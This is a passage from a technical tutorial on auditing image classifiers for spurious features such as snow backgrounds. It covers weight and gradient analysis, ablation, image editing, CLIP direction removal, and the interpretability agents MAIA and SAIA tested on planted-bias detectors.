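In the last layer before the class scores, a unit adds its weight times its activation to each score. Suppose the snow unit has a weight of 0.8 for "husky" and 0 for "wolf". Its average activation is 2.0 on huskies in snow and 0.3 on huskies elsewhere. Losing the snow should therefore lower the husky score by

0.8 × (2.0 − 0.3) = 1.36

With two classes, the probability depends only on the margin m, which is the husky score minus the wolf score:

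P(husky) = 1 / (1 + e^(−m))

If a husky in snow has a margin of 1.0, the classifier gives "husky" a probability of 73%. Without the snow, the margin falls to −0.36 and the probability to 41%, so the answer changes to "wolf". A husky with a margin of 4.0 would lose the same 1.36, but its probability would fall only from 98% to 93%.

The calculation uses the difference between the two averages because the unit is slightly active even without snow. It also needs the weights for both classes. If the snow unit had a weight of 0.8 for "wolf" as well, both scores would fall by 1.36 and the probability would stay at 73%. In a classifier with many classes, the auditor should compare the weight for the suspected class with the weights for its closest rivals.

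Last-layer weights can predict specific mistakes. *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* describes a unit in a ResNet18 whose label mentioned both animals and vehicles, and whose weights strongly affected the classes "amphibian", "hermit crab" and "jeep". When the researchers pasted a military vehicle from one picture into another, the network classified the edited picture as "amphibian". The pasted vehicle must have activated other units too, so the experiment can't show how much of the change in output came from this one.

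The researchers considered "amphibian" completely unrelated to a military vehicle, but ImageNet's "amphibian" class contains amphibious vehicles, so the mistake is more reasonable than it sounds. An auditor should look at some pictures from a class before deciding that a weight is suspicious.

Weights are less informative in earlier layers, because a unit's effect passes through later layers. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, studied neurons in four language models whose weights promote or suppress words such as "true" and "false". The labels were easy to read, but in each model only one or two of these neurons reliably supported the model's verdict on whether a statement was true. Others had no effect or opposed it.

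### Using gradients

A gradient measures how much the class score changes for a tiny increase in a unit's activation. Multiplying it by the difference in activation, 1.7 for the snow unit, estimates the effect of removing the snow. In the last layer the gradient equals the weight, so the estimate is again 1.36. In earlier layers the gradient includes the effects of all the layers that follow. A single backward pass through the network computes the gradients for every unit.

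The estimate can be badly wrong because it assumes that the slope stays the same. Suppose a later layer's response to the snow unit stops changing once the unit's activation passes 1. At an activation of 2.0, a tiny change has no effect, so the gradient is zero and the unit looks irrelevant. Reducing the activation to 0.3 would still change the output. Gradients are therefore useful for deciding which units to test first, but a gradient of zero doesn't rule out that the classifier relies on a unit.

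### Switching the unit off

Ablation captures how later layers respond to a large change in the unit's activation, which a gradient does not. The result depends on the value that replaces the activation. The table continues the husky example and assumes that half of the husky pictures show snow.

| Value of the snow unit | Margin | Probability of "husky" |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 (unchanged) | 1.00 | 73% |
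| 1.15 (average over all huskies) | 0.32 | 58% |
| 0.3 (average without snow) | −0.36 | 41% |
| 0 | −0.60 | 35% |

An auditor who used the overall average would conclude that the classifier still answers "husky". The average over images without snow is better here because it's the value the unit would normally take without snow. Ahmad and colleagues describe each ablation as a dose, and point out that zero and the overall average are different doses on different inputs.

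*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) warns that ablation can put a network into unnatural states. If the snow unit is off while other units still detect a sledge and white ground, that combination of activations may never have occurred in training, and the network's answer might change for that reason alone.

Ablation can also make a unit look less important than it is, because the rest of the network may compensate. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) describes this in language models. When the researchers removed some attention heads, which move information between positions in a transformer, other heads became more important, so ablation and direct measurements of each part's contribution agreed much less than the researchers had expected.

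Some of this compensation is a side effect of LayerNorm, a step that rescales activations to a standard size. If one contribution disappears, the rescaling makes the others larger. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* attributes up to about 30% of the compensation to this step on average. Vision transformers also use LayerNorm, but a standard ResNet rescales with constants that don't change after training, so it doesn't compensate in this way.

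Ahmad and colleagues argue that the compensating parts were already counteracting the main neuron before its removal. As they weakened that neuron's signal, the counteracting effect shrank roughly in proportion. They found this pattern in 52 of the 81 neurons and directions that the main neurons could affect, while another 16 reinforced the signal. Suppose an early snow unit raises the husky margin by 1.4 along one route and lowers it by 0.9 along another. Ablating the unit lowers the margin by 0.5, which is the correct net effect but understates how much the later layers use snow.

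These studies all used language models, so it is uncertain how large the problem is in image classifiers. A sensible precaution is to switch off the units labelled "snow" both one at a time and all together, and to compare the effect with that of switching off the same number of random units.

The auditor should measure the unit's effect on the pictures where the bias would matter. If only 1% of the test huskies stand on bare ground, the snow unit could cause a mistake on every one of them and barely affect overall accuracy. Ranking units by their effect on overall accuracy can therefore leave out the ones an audit needs to find. In *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, removing units whose labels combined very different things, such as dog faces and cupcakes, hurt accuracy less than removing random units. The researchers still suspected that those units made the network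 easy to fool.

### Deleting the units that detect text

The same 2022 paper contains an early test of whether neuron labels can help remove a planted bias. The researchers took 1,000 training pictures from each of ten ImageNet classes and wrote the correct class name in the top-left corner of half of them. They trained a new ResNet18, which could learn to read the name instead of recognising the object. The test set had 100 pictures per class, each with a randomly chosen class name in the corner, so the text was usually wrong.

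The network got 58.8% of these pictures right, compared with 69.9% on pictures without misleading text. The experiment then had four steps:

1. Use MILAN to describe 1,024 units.
2. Select the units whose descriptions contain "text", "word" or "letter". There were 300.
3. Switch off each of these units on its own and measure how much accuracy falls on validation pictures, which the researchers had held back from the training data.
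4. Delete the units one after another, starting with those whose loss did the least harm.

Deleting 13 units raised accuracy on the misleading pictures by 4.9 points, to 63.7%. But the researchers chose that number by measuring accuracy on those same pictures, which an auditor who doesn't yet know the bias couldn't do. When they instead stopped just before validation accuracy began to fall for good, they deleted eight units and gained 3.1 points, which is the fairer figure.

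The improvement might have come from the ordering rather than the labels. To check this, the researchers ranked all the units by the same measure, regardless of label, and deleted them in that order. Accuracy rose by less than one point. The labels therefore helped find units that lowered accuracy when the text was wrong.

Most of the network's reliance on text remained after the deletions. Misleading text had lowered its accuracy by 11.1 points. Deleting 13 units recovered 44% of that loss, and deleting eight recovered 28%. The order of deletion is a likely reason. The validation pictures came from the training data, so about half of them carried the correct class name. On those pictures, a unit that detects the name well improves accuracy, so deleting it looks harmful. The procedure therefore left the most influential text units until last and stopped before reaching them.

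Testing the units one at a time adds to the problem, because if several units detect the same word, deleting any one of them has little effect, even though the group may be essential. Some of the 300 units probably also detected parts of objects, so deleting them would damage legitimate recognition. An auditor could reduce both problems by ranking groups of text units by their effect on pictures with wrong names, or could instead select units worth keeping, as Rott Shaham and colleagues later had their agent do.

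Later researchers have applied the same idea to CLIP, which can misclassify an object as whatever is written on it. *Dyslexify* (2025) finds the attention heads that add information about written text to CLIP's summary of a picture and sets their contribution to zero. *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026) also switches off heads that respond to text, and acknowledges that this reduces CLIP's ability to read signs and other text in a scene.

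The heads in the 2026 study responded to scrambled letters much as they did to real words, with rank correlations of 0.98 and 0.79, so "writing" would be a better label for them than "words". The difference matters when judging the repair, because changing the word or the font shouldn't defeat it, but handwriting or badly distorted letters might.

### Removing background directions from CLIP

Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues (2026), in *From Weights to Concepts*, used labels to remove background information from CLIP. They tested the method on Waterbirds, a set of pictures of landbirds and waterbirds against land or water backgrounds. CLIP classified 73.5% of the pictures correctly overall, but only 47.9% in the worst of the four combinations of bird and background.

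Their method, SITH, labels directions inside CLIP's attention heads from the weights alone, without collecting exemplars. Each head has a matrix W that determines what information it passes on. The method splits this matrix into 64 parts:

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + … + σ₆₄u₆₄v₆₄ᵀ

Each u is a direction that the head reads from, each v is the direction it writes to in response, and σ is the strength of that connection. The directions v are called singular vectors. For each one, SITH does the following:

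1. Project v into the space of CLIP's embeddings, where the program can compare it with words.
2. Choose the closest match from a list of 1.35 million concepts. Work out what it leaves unexplained, then add a concept that fits the remainder and resembles the concepts already chosen. Repeat until there are five.
3. Have a language model, GPT-5-mini, rate from 1 to 5 how closely the five concepts relate to backgrounds or locations.
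4. If the rating is 3 or higher, set σ to zero, which removes that part of the head.

The five concepts for one vector included "late december", "winterwear" and "barren trees in winter". If the husky classifier were built on CLIP, an auditor would want to test a vector like that one.

The researchers applied SITH to the 4,096 singular vectors in the last four layers. For comparison, they removed the same number of vectors at random and tried TextSpan, an older method that labels and removes whole heads.

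| Parts removed | Accuracy overall | Accuracy in the worst group |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.5% | 47.9% |
| Random vectors | 72.0% | 45.1% |
| Whole heads (TextSpan) | 81.8% | 68.0% |
| Vectors rated as background (SITH) | 82.7% | 70.6% |

The random removals show that the gain came from choosing the right vectors. This is strong evidence that CLIP was relying on the backgrounds and that the labels identified many of the directions responsible. But removing whole heads produced most of the gain, and the finer labels added 2.6 points in the worst group.

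Because SITH doesn't need exemplars, it can label a direction for something that the auditor's pictures don't show. It does use the average embedding of a large collection of photographs to make pictures and words easier to compare. It depends on CLIP's shared space for pictures and text, so it doesn't transfer directly to an ordinary classifier such as the dog classifier. The experiment removed all the suspected vectors together, so it can't show how much any one of them mattered.

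### Ranking concepts by their role in mistakes

The researchers told GPT-5-mini to look for backgrounds. To rank concepts without annotations of the bias, Vitry and colleagues instead looked at which changes inside the classifier would correct its mistakes.

Their method first takes all the pictures that the classifier assigns to one class, cuts them into patches, and records the activations in the last layer before the class scores. It then approximates these activations as sums of a few directions, ten in the Waterbirds test, none of which can have a negative amount. Each direction is a candidate concept. The remaining steps use misclassified pictures:

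1. Compute the gradient of the classifier's error with respect to the activations.
2. Change the activations in the direction that reduces the error.
3. Record which concepts this change adds or removes.

Suppose the classifier misses a waterbird standing on land. The bird is already in the picture, so the change is likely to add water. If the classifier mistakes a landbird over the sea for a waterbird, the change is likely to take water away. A concept's bias score averages these two tendencies:

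score = ½ (net share of missed pictures where it appears + net share of false alarms where it disappears)

If water appears in 14 of 20 missed waterbirds and disappears from 6 of 10 false alarms, with no changes the other way, its score is ½ (0.7 + 0.6) = 0.65. The researchers treated any score above 0.55 as a likely bias.

The gradient adds limited information here because, with two classes and a plain weighted sum in the last layer, it points along the difference between the two classes' weights for every picture and varies only in size. Apart from that, pictures differ only in which concepts were present before the change. The score therefore favours a concept that the weights connect to the class and whose presence or absence correlates with the mistakes, which is still a reasonable description of a spurious feature.

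To test whether the classifier relied on the high-scoring concepts, the researchers removed them from the activations, rescaled the activations to their original overall size, and ran the rest of the classifier. They did this on Waterbirds, on celebrity portraits in which most people with blond hair were women, and on handwritten digits in which each digit usually had a particular colour. The table gives accuracy in the worst group, averaged over ten runs.

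| Pictures | Unchanged | High-scoring concepts removed | Random concepts removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 45.9% | 63.8% | 43.7% |
| Portraits (blond or not) | 43.4% | 53.8% | 45.4% |
| Coloured digits | 31.2% | 23.0% | 11.1% |

The Waterbirds result is convincing. Another program labelled the concepts with words such as "wave" and "sea" for waterbirds and "bamboo" for landbirds, which matches the known bias. The comparison for the portraits is less certain, because the effect of removing random concepts varied widely between runs.

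For the digits, removing the suspected concepts lowered accuracy on the worst-performing group. The researchers think that colour and shape shared the same directions, so removing one damaged the other. An auditor who saw only that accuracy fell might conclude that the concepts were legitimate. A drop in accuracy after ablation shows that the classifier used either the concept or something mixed up with it, but doesn't show which.

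The portraits also show that an auditor can establish reliance without knowing what the classifier relies on. For one concept tied to "blond", the labels were all about hair, and the patches mostly showed long hair. No concept had a correlation above 0.4 with the person's recorded sex. Removing the concepts changed the classifier's decisions, but it's hard to say whether the concept with hair labels represented hair colour, hair length or being a woman.

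The method needs enough mistakes to analyse, and it doesn't remove all of the bias. Methods that retrain a classifier using labelled backgrounds reach 86.7% to 92.9% accuracy in the worst Waterbirds group, though with a larger network. The auditor can use the ranking to decide what to test, then test it by changing the pictures.

### Editing the picture

If the auditor replaces the snow behind a husky and leaves the dog unchanged, every unit receives an input that could plausibly occur. Zaigrajew and colleagues used this kind of edit to check the labels from LINE. They took pictures that strongly activated a unit in a scene classifier and instructed an image-editing model, Qwen-Image-Edit-2511, to remove the labelled concept. When it removed a volcano or a steam train, the activation of the corresponding unit fell almost to zero.

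This test shows that the unit depends on the concept, but not that the classifier depends on the unit, because Zaigrajew and colleagues measured the unit's activation and not the class scores. An auditor should record both measurements.

| Snow unit after the edit | Husky score after the edit | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Falls | Falls | The classifier relies on snow, perhaps through this unit |
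| Falls | Stays the same | The label fits, but the snow has no overall effect on this score |
| Stays the same | Falls | The classifier relies on snow through other units, or the edit changed something else that matters |
| Stays the same | Stays the same | The edit failed, or the label is wrong and the classifier doesn't use snow |

Image editors often change more or less than the auditor intended. In the LINE experiment, some edits left part of the concept in the picture and others altered unrelated features. Some edited pictures also had a different resolution from the originals, which may have lowered the activations by itself. Zaigrajew and colleagues noticed this when they increased the number of pictures, so a larger sample won't remove the error. Someone has to inspect the edited pictures and give both versions the same resolution.

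It also helps to have the editor remove something irrelevant, such as a fence post, from the same picture. If the husky score falls as much as it did when the snow was removed, the editing itself probably caused both drops. Whatever replaces the snow can also affect the score. If most wolves in the training data stood in forest, moving the husky to a forest adds evidence for "wolf" as well as removing evidence for "husky". Trying a beach, a street and a plain floor helps separate the two effects.

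The auditor can measure how much of an edit's effect passes through the unit by holding the unit at its original activation. Suppose that editing out the snow lowers the unit's activation from 2.0 to 0.3 and the husky margin from 1.0 to −1.1, a drop of 2.1. The auditor then runs the edited picture again with the unit held at 2.0. The margin rises by 1.36 to 0.26, and the answer returns to "husky". The snow unit therefore accounts for about 65% of the drop. The other 35% passes through other units, perhaps with labels such as "white ground" or "winter", which the classifier would still use if its owner deleted only the unit labelled "snow".

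## Agents that run their own experiments

To find out whether a unit detects snow or huskies, an auditor has to think of a test, make the pictures, read the activations and decide what to try next. An agent, which is a language model that writes and runs programs, can do all of this, choosing each experiment after seeing the results of the previous one. MILAN and CLIP-Dissect label a unit in a single pass over a fixed set of pictures. LINE tries several concepts in turn but always follows the same steps, whereas an agent can switch from drawing new pictures to editing old ones when the results are unclear.

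### How MAIA examines a unit

Rott Shaham and colleagues built their agent, MAIA, on GPT-4V, an OpenAI model from 2023 that reads both pictures and text. It receives a question, such as which units in a layer respond to forested backgrounds, and instructions for using these tools:

| Tool | What it does |
|---|---|
| Unit | Returns the unit's activation for any picture and highlights the most active regions |
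| Exemplars | Finds the 15 pictures in a collection that activate the unit most |
| Generator (Stable Diffusion 1.5) | Draws a picture from a written prompt |
| Editor (InstructPix2Pix) | Changes a picture according to a written instruction |
| Describer | Has a fresh copy of GPT-4V, which hasn't seen the earlier experiments, describe pictures or summarise what they share |
| Log | Saves results for later experiments |

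Suppose a one-pass method has labelled a unit in the dog classifier "bulldog", and the auditor asks MAIA to describe the same unit. With invented activations, the work might go like this:

1. MAIA fetches the exemplars. All 15 show bulldogs in jungle.
2. It lists the possible explanations: bulldogs, jungle, or bulldogs only when they are in jungle.
3. It generates a bulldog on a beach, a corgi in jungle and a jungle without a dog. The activations are 1, 7 and 8.
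4. These pictures differ in many ways, so it takes one picture of a bulldog in jungle and replaces the jungle with a beach. The activation falls from 8 to 1.
5. It generates a lawn and a hedge, to see whether any greenery will do. The activations are 2 and 3.
6. It writes a longer description and a short label, "jungle".

The exemplars could hardly have settled the question, because all 15 contain both the dog and the jungle. In the paper's own examples, MAIA compares a bow tie on a pet with one on a child, and adds antelope horns to a horse.

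### Testing the agent's labels

Rott Shaham and colleagues ran MAIA on 100 units from each of three vision models and compared its labels with MILAN's. For every label, GPT-4 wrote seven prompts for pictures that should activate the unit and seven for pictures that should not. The researchers pooled the prompts from all the labelling methods, and another copy of GPT-4 picked the ones that best fitted each label. The image generator DALL-E 3 then generated the pictures.

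Pooling the prompts helps expose a label that covers only one of a unit's meanings. If a unit responds to trains and dogs but is labeled "trains", the pictures that should leave it inactive may include a dog. But the pool will contain a dog only if another method has proposed one, so the test can't expose the incomplete label this way if every method misses the dogs.

Rott Shaham and colleagues found that in ResNet-152, a large convolutional classifier, pictures chosen to fit MAIA's labels produced an average activation of 3.50, compared with 2.99 for MILAN's. Nearly all of the difference came from the last block, where the averages were 7.10 and 5.41. In earlier layers the two were almost the same. An auditor looking for backgrounds or people will mostly be reading labels from late layers, where MAIA's experiments seem to help. In early layers, a one-pass label may be just as good and takes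 much less computation.

A high activation on generated pictures doesn't prove that a label is right, so the researchers also built 85 synthetic units whose correct labels they knew. Each unit is a small program that passes a picture to Grounding DINO, a model that finds objects described in a text prompt, and uses that model's confidence as the activation. A second model outlines the object, so that MAIA gets the same kind of highlighted picture that it gets from a real unit.

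The synthetic units come in three kinds. Some respond to one concept, such as stripes. Others respond to either of two, such as a dog or a musical instrument, and so imitate polysemantic units. The rest respond to one concept only in the presence of another, such as a dog if there is also a leash. This last kind matters for bias audits because a real unit may respond to bulldogs only in a jungle, and either "bulldog" or "jungle" alone would be a misleading label.

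Human judges compared labels from MAIA and MILAN with the correct label and chose MAIA's as the better match 73% of the time. MAIA also did about as well as human experts. However, synthetic units are easier to label than many real ones. They respond only to things Grounding DINO can find from a text prompt, which rules out edges and patterns such as the spoke-like shape shared by flower petals and bicycle wheels. They also never respond weakly to many unrelated things.

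The researchers also tested MAIA with some of its tools removed. It did worse without either exemplars or generated pictures, so the two are complementary. MAIA uses the exemplars to decide where to start and the generated pictures to test its idea. On a sample of CLIP's units, its labels produced an average activation of 2.34 with exemplars alone and 4.34 when it could also generate pictures with DALL-E 3. The researchers conclude that better tools will make the agent better. Part of the gain from adding DALL-E 3 may be an artefact, though, because DALL-E 3 also generated the test pictures, much as LINE shared a generator with CoSy.

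### How the experiments go wrong

MAIA sometimes stops testing too early. In one case it generated an underwater scene that activated the unit more than any exemplar had. It then ran no further tests and gave the unit a label that fitted little beyond that one picture. This is confirmation bias, and having a fresh copy of GPT-4V describe the pictures did not prevent it. To detect it, an auditor can check the log to see whether MAIA ever tried a picture that could have disproved its final label.

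MAIA also draws conclusions from too few pictures. Suppose a unit's activation ranges from 2 to 8 on jungle scenes and from 1 to 4 on beach scenes, depending on the light and the camera angle. With one picture of each, the beach could score higher. To avoid this, the auditor can instruct MAIA to generate several pictures for each prompt and compare the average activations.

Other errors come from the image tools. Stable Diffusion tends to attach attributes to the wrong object, so a prompt for a brown dog beside a white fence may produce a white dog. InstructPix2Pix struggles with unusual changes, such as replacing a person with a vase, and with instructions that depend on position. It also handles removals badly, so the researchers told MAIA to ask for replacements, such as a plain shirt in place of a bow tie. If the edit leaves the bow tie in the image and the agent doesn't notice, the unchanged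 activation will look like evidence that the bow tie is irrelevant.

Newer models may make fewer of these mistakes than GPT-4V did. They would still need pictures that show what the prompt asked for.

### Sorting the dog classifier's units

Rott Shaham and colleagues also used MAIA on a classifier with a known problem, a ResNet18 that they had trained on the easy version of Spawrious. The experiment had four steps:

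1. Fit a new final layer with a penalty on the size of its weights, which sets most of them to zero. This left the 50 most informative of the 512 units.
2. Have MAIA test each of the 50 and decide whether it responds to one breed regardless of the background. It kept 22.
3. Fit the final layer again, using only those 22 units.
4. Measure accuracy on test pictures in which the breeds have different backgrounds.

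The first three steps used Spawrious pictures only from the unbalanced set, where each breed usually has its own background, but MAIA could also generate its own pictures. MAIA was told what kind of pictures the classifier was trained on and what "spurious" meant, but not which backgrounds went with which breeds. It often generated pictures of all four breeds in several settings. If a unit's exemplars shared a background, MAIA tested whether that background was what activated the unit.

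| Units in the final layer | Pictures used to fit it | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All 512 (original model) | Unbalanced | 73.1% |
| 50, chosen statistically | Unbalanced | 77.9% |
| 22 of the 50, at random | Unbalanced | 70.5% |
| 22, chosen statistically | Unbalanced | 75.7% |
| 22 of the 50, chosen by MAIA | Unbalanced | 83.7% |
| 147, chosen statistically | Balanced | 83.0% |
| 22, chosen statistically | Balanced | 86.5% |

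Cutting the 50 units to 22 by either of the other methods lowered accuracy, so using fewer units can't explain MAIA's result. In the unbalanced pictures, jungle predicts "bulldog" almost perfectly, so a statistical method applied to them gives no basis for discarding a jungle unit. MAIA generated the missing combinations, such as a corgi in a jungle, and so could discard that unit.

An auditor who already suspects that backgrounds bias the classifier could collect 320 pictures in which breed and background are unrelated, choose 22 units with an ordinary statistical method, and do slightly better than MAIA, as the balanced rows show. MAIA is more useful when the auditor doesn't know what to balance.

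The conditions also suited MAIA. Stable Diffusion 1.4 had generated the whole dataset, and MAIA generated its test pictures with version 1.5, so they probably looked much like the training pictures. An image generator would produce less convincing X-rays. The 83.7% comes from a single selection of 22 units, and it is unclear how much a second run would differ. MAIA also judged only the units, not whether the classifier relied on them. The evidence that the classifier had relied on the 28 rejected units is that accuracy rose after they were removed.

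### Questioning the class scores

A class score is also one number per picture, so an agent can examine it with the same tools. Rott Shaham and colleagues tried this on ResNet-152. They gave MAIA the name of an ImageNet class and asked it to find settings in which the classifier gave pictures of that class a low probability, or a subset of the class that the classifier scored clearly higher than the rest. MAIA found such a subset for some classes and reported that the classifier behaved uniformly on others, such as "flagpole".

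The researchers call the experiment exploratory and say it found only broad categories of failure. Nobody knew the correct answers, so the results can't show how many biases MAIA missed or wrongly reported. A label of "uniform" means MAIA found no difference among the pictures it chose to test. The researchers warn that MAIA's failure to find a problem is not evidence that there isn't one.

Li and colleagues developed this approach into a separate agent, SAIA, in October 2025. It works only with class scores and runs on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024. Its main addition is a test of its own conclusion:

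1. SAIA looks at the real pictures with the highest scores for a class and proposes attributes that might explain them.
2. It generates and edits pictures to test each proposal, then states a conclusion.
3. A separate copy of the language model writes ten prompts for pictures of the object with the attribute and ten for pictures of it without.
4. An image generator draws the pictures, and the classifier scores them.
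5. If the average scores of the two groups are too close, SAIA receives the results and starts again. It stops after ten rounds at most, and usually after two to four.

The Li and colleagues poster describes one SAIA run on a suit detector. SAIA first concluded that the detector relied on corporate settings. When it tested this conclusion, some pictures of offices scored low and some pictures without offices scored high, so it tried other explanations, including the camera angle and the sex of the wearer. It then concluded that the detector relied on a man wearing the suit. This time the example pictures that fitted the conclusion scored between 0.65 and 0.75, and the others between 0.17 and 0.27. MAIA could have ended with "corporate settings", because its procedure doesn't require it to test a conclusion after reaching it.

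### 130 detectors with planted biases

To measure how often SAIA is right, Li and colleagues built 130 object detectors, each with a planted bias. The biases are of 18 types, such as a red object, a wooden object, a beach background or an older person. Each detector combines two existing models. Grounding DINO gives a score D for the object, and another model checks the attribute: SigLIP for colours, materials and settings, and FairFace, a classifier of faces, for sex and age. The detector's output is:

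- D, if the object and the attribute are both present
- (1 − α) × D, if only the object is present
- a random number between 0 and 0.1, if the object is absent

The number α sets the strength of the bias. The paper describes α as the multiplying factor itself, which would make 0.9 a weak bias. In the poster's formula, given above, 0.9 is a strong bias, and the paper's results are consistent with that formula.

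Suppose Grounding DINO gives a bird in a forest a score of 0.8, and the detector has a planted preference for beaches. With α = 0.5 the output is 0.4, and with α = 0.9 it is 0.08, which is within the range for pictures with no bird. At the stronger setting, the detector can barely detect birds away from beaches. The results for α = 0.5 are more relevant to practice because most auditors are looking for much subtler faults.

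The main measure is the predictiveness score. A language model reads the agent's description of the bias and writes prompts for ten pictures that should score high and ten that should score low. A cut-off then sorts the detector's scores for these pictures into high and low. If nine of the first ten are high and eight of the other ten are low, predictiveness is 17/20 = 0.85. Guessing would give about 0.5.

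Li and colleagues compared SAIA with three alternatives:

- a MILAN-style method that describes the bias from the highest-scoring pictures alone
- a MAIA-style agent with the same tools and language model as SAIA, but no test of its conclusion
- ten MAIA-style agents, from which the researchers kept the description with the highest predictiveness

SAIA's average predictiveness rose over the rounds and exceeded all three at both strengths of bias, coming close to the correct description's score. Some improvement was to be expected, because SAIA keeps working until it passes a test much like the one used to grade it. The comparison with the ten agents partly addresses this concern, since they also had several attempts and a selection by predictiveness but still did worse.

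SAIA's advantage looks smaller when its descriptions are compared with the planted answer. GPT-4 read the correct description and two candidates, one from SAIA and one from an alternative, and had to choose the closer one. For one strength of bias, it chose SAIA's in 59% to 62% of trials, where 50% would mean no difference. Because GPT-4 couldn't declare a tie, a rate of 60% could mean that the two descriptions were equally good for 80% of the detectors and SAIA's was better for the other 20%. So in many cases, looking once at the highest-scoring pictures may have been nearly enough.

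### Biases the agent missed

About 60 of the 130 detectors have a bias related to sex or age, and in half of these the bias contradicts a stereotype. For example, one apron detector scores higher when the wearer is a woman, and another when the wearer is a man. SAIA's descriptions of the detectors that contradict stereotypes were less predictive, although these descriptions still improved over the rounds. Li and colleagues think the language model's own assumptions limit which hypotheses it proposes.

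The image generator is also biased. It nearly always drew a man when SAIA asked for "a person wearing a tie". If the detector gives higher scores to ties worn by men, all these pictures of men score high, and the scores don't reveal that the wearer's sex matters. The researchers tested this by changing "a person" in the prompts to "a man" or "a woman" in varying proportions. SAIA found the bias every time, but it needed more rounds when most of the pictures showed men. An auditor can avoid this delay by specifying the sex, age and skin colour of the people in every prompt.

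SAIA also coped fairly well with pictures that didn't match its prompts. When the researchers blanked half of the prompts, so that the generator drew something unrelated, SAIA noticed in 80% of the affected trials and either ignored those pictures or edited a real one instead. But unrelated pictures are the easiest kind to spot. SAIA is more likely to miss a subtly wrong background in a picture with the right object.

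Detectors with two planted attributes were harder. Li and colleagues built five that require both attributes, such as one for a wooden bench on a beach, and five that accept either.

| Detector | Agent | Found both | Found one | Found neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needs both attributes | SAIA | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Needs both attributes | MAIA-style | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| Accepts either attribute | SAIA | 1 | 1 | 3 |
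| Accepts either attribute | MAIA-style | 0 | 2 | 3 |

Testing the conclusion helps when the detector responds only if two conditions are met. If SAIA's conclusion is "wooden benches", some wooden benches in the test will be in parks and score low, which shows that the conclusion is incomplete.

Editing one attribute at a time can miss both attributes when either one is enough to keep the score high. If the agent changes a wooden bench on a beach to metal, the beach keeps the score high. If it instead moves the wooden bench to a street, the wood keeps the score high. Each edit suggests that the attribute it changed is irrelevant. The researchers suspect that SAIA stops once it has found one attribute, but that can't explain why it found neither attribute for three detectors. For the bench detector, SAIA attributed the bias to traditional park benches in natural settings, which are often wooden.

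Real classifiers probably have many dependencies of this kind. A husky classifier might accept snow, a sledge or a harness as a sign of a husky. An auditor should therefore also start from pictures that contain none of the suspected attributes and add them one at a time.

### What planted biases can and cannot show

When a bias is planted, the auditor has a correct answer to compare with, which is almost never true for real classifiers. If an agent misses a strong, simple planted bias, there is little reason to trust it to find a weak one. Finding a planted bias is much weaker evidence that the agent can find biases in real classifiers, because planted biases are easier to find in several ways.

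The most obvious limitation is that every planted bias began as a phrase, such as "beach", which the agent had to recover. A classifier can learn to depend on something that no short phrase describes, such as the texture that one hospital's scanner leaves in its images. SAIA's instructions also list lighting, setting, race, sex and age as places to look, and give a preference for surfboards on beaches as an example. A good result on the benchmark therefore shows that the agent can choose the right item from a familiar range, with hints from its instructions.

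The benchmark also can't measure false alarms. SAIA is instructed to reveal biases, and because all 130 detectors have a planted bias, an agent's score doesn't suffer if it always reports one. Adding detectors without a planted bias would help, but Grounding DINO has biases of its own. If it recognises birds better against sand, for example, the benchmark would count a correct report of that bias as an error.

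The part of an audit that researchers can test depends on where they plant the bias. MAIA's synthetic units have known labels but don't belong to any classifier, so researchers can't use them to test whether an agent identifies the units a classifier relies on. SAIA's detectors have known biases in their outputs, but those biases come from a rule added from outside, not from learned units. Spawrious plants the bias in the training pictures and lets the network learn it. This is the most realistic of the three approaches, but only the content of the pictures is certain, so researchers still have to measure how much of the bias the network learned.

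Li and colleagues also ran SAIA on CLIP and YOLOv8, an object detector for driving, neither of which had planted biases. Besides the findings about teachers and pedestrians, SAIA reported that CLIP associates scientists with traditional laboratories, and that YOLOv8 detects cyclists best from behind or at 45 degrees. The researchers then checked the findings on real photographs. The table gives the average score with and without the reported attribute.

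| Model and class | Generated pictures: with / without | Real photographs: with / without |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, teacher | 0.22 / 0.17 | 0.25 / 0.23 |
| CLIP, scientist | 0.22 / 0.16 | 0.21 / 0.17 |
| CLIP, wine glass | 0.27 / 0.21 | 0.21 / 0.20 |
| YOLOv8, cyclist | 0.35 / 0.32 | 0.18 / 0.03 |
| YOLOv8, pedestrian | 0.54 / 0.33 | 0.49 / 0.07 |

All five differences have the same direction in the photographs, but their sizes change a lot. CLIP's differences shrink, and the one for wine glasses almost disappears. CLIP classifies a picture by choosing the description most similar to it, so a difference of 0.01 in similarity affects the answer only if another description is about equally similar.

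The differences are larger for YOLOv8, and the one for pedestrians would be alarming if the detector were used in a car. But the comparison used different photographs rather than edited versions of the same ones, so pedestrians away from crossings may also have been smaller, darker or partly hidden. The poster describes the dependence as "side-view walking poses in urban crossing contexts", which combines a pose with a place. To show that crosswalks cause the difference, an auditor would have to edit them out of the same photographs and leave the people unchanged.

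### What is lost by leaving out the units

SAIA needs only black-box access, and it measures the change in a classifier's output, which is what matters to the people the classifier affects. Polysemantic units and compensation between layers are not obstacles, because the score already includes their combined effect.

There are also fewer class scores to examine than units. Li and colleagues put the cost of a full ten-round experiment at about $3, with each round taking 10 to 20 minutes. Auditing the dog classifier's four class scores would cost at most $12. At the same price per unit, examining the 2,048 units in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet50 would cost about $6,000.

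However, SAIA may never test an attribute that a unit's label would have suggested. Working with units also makes a repair easier. The researchers used MAIA's verdicts on the dog classifier to decide which 28 units to leave out, whereas a finding from SAIA doesn't identify units to remove, so a repair may require new training pictures.

The two approaches complement each other. An auditor could label the last layer with a quick one-pass method, then give an agent like SAIA the labels of the units that contribute most to a class score as its first hypotheses. A correct label might identify something the agent wouldn't otherwise have tested, and testing a wrong one would waste only a few images.

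### Later agents and cheaper alternatives

MAIA depended on a commercial model with usage limits and fees, and its designers made its tools replaceable so that open ones could be substituted as they improved. A successor, OpenMAIA, followed in 2025. Zaigrajew and colleagues consider both agents complex and hard to follow, and offer LINE as a simpler alternative. But their benchmark comparison included neither agent, so LINE's high scores don't show that a fixed loop labels units better than an agent. LINE also lacks a picture-editing tool, which MAIA needs when an object and its background always appear together.

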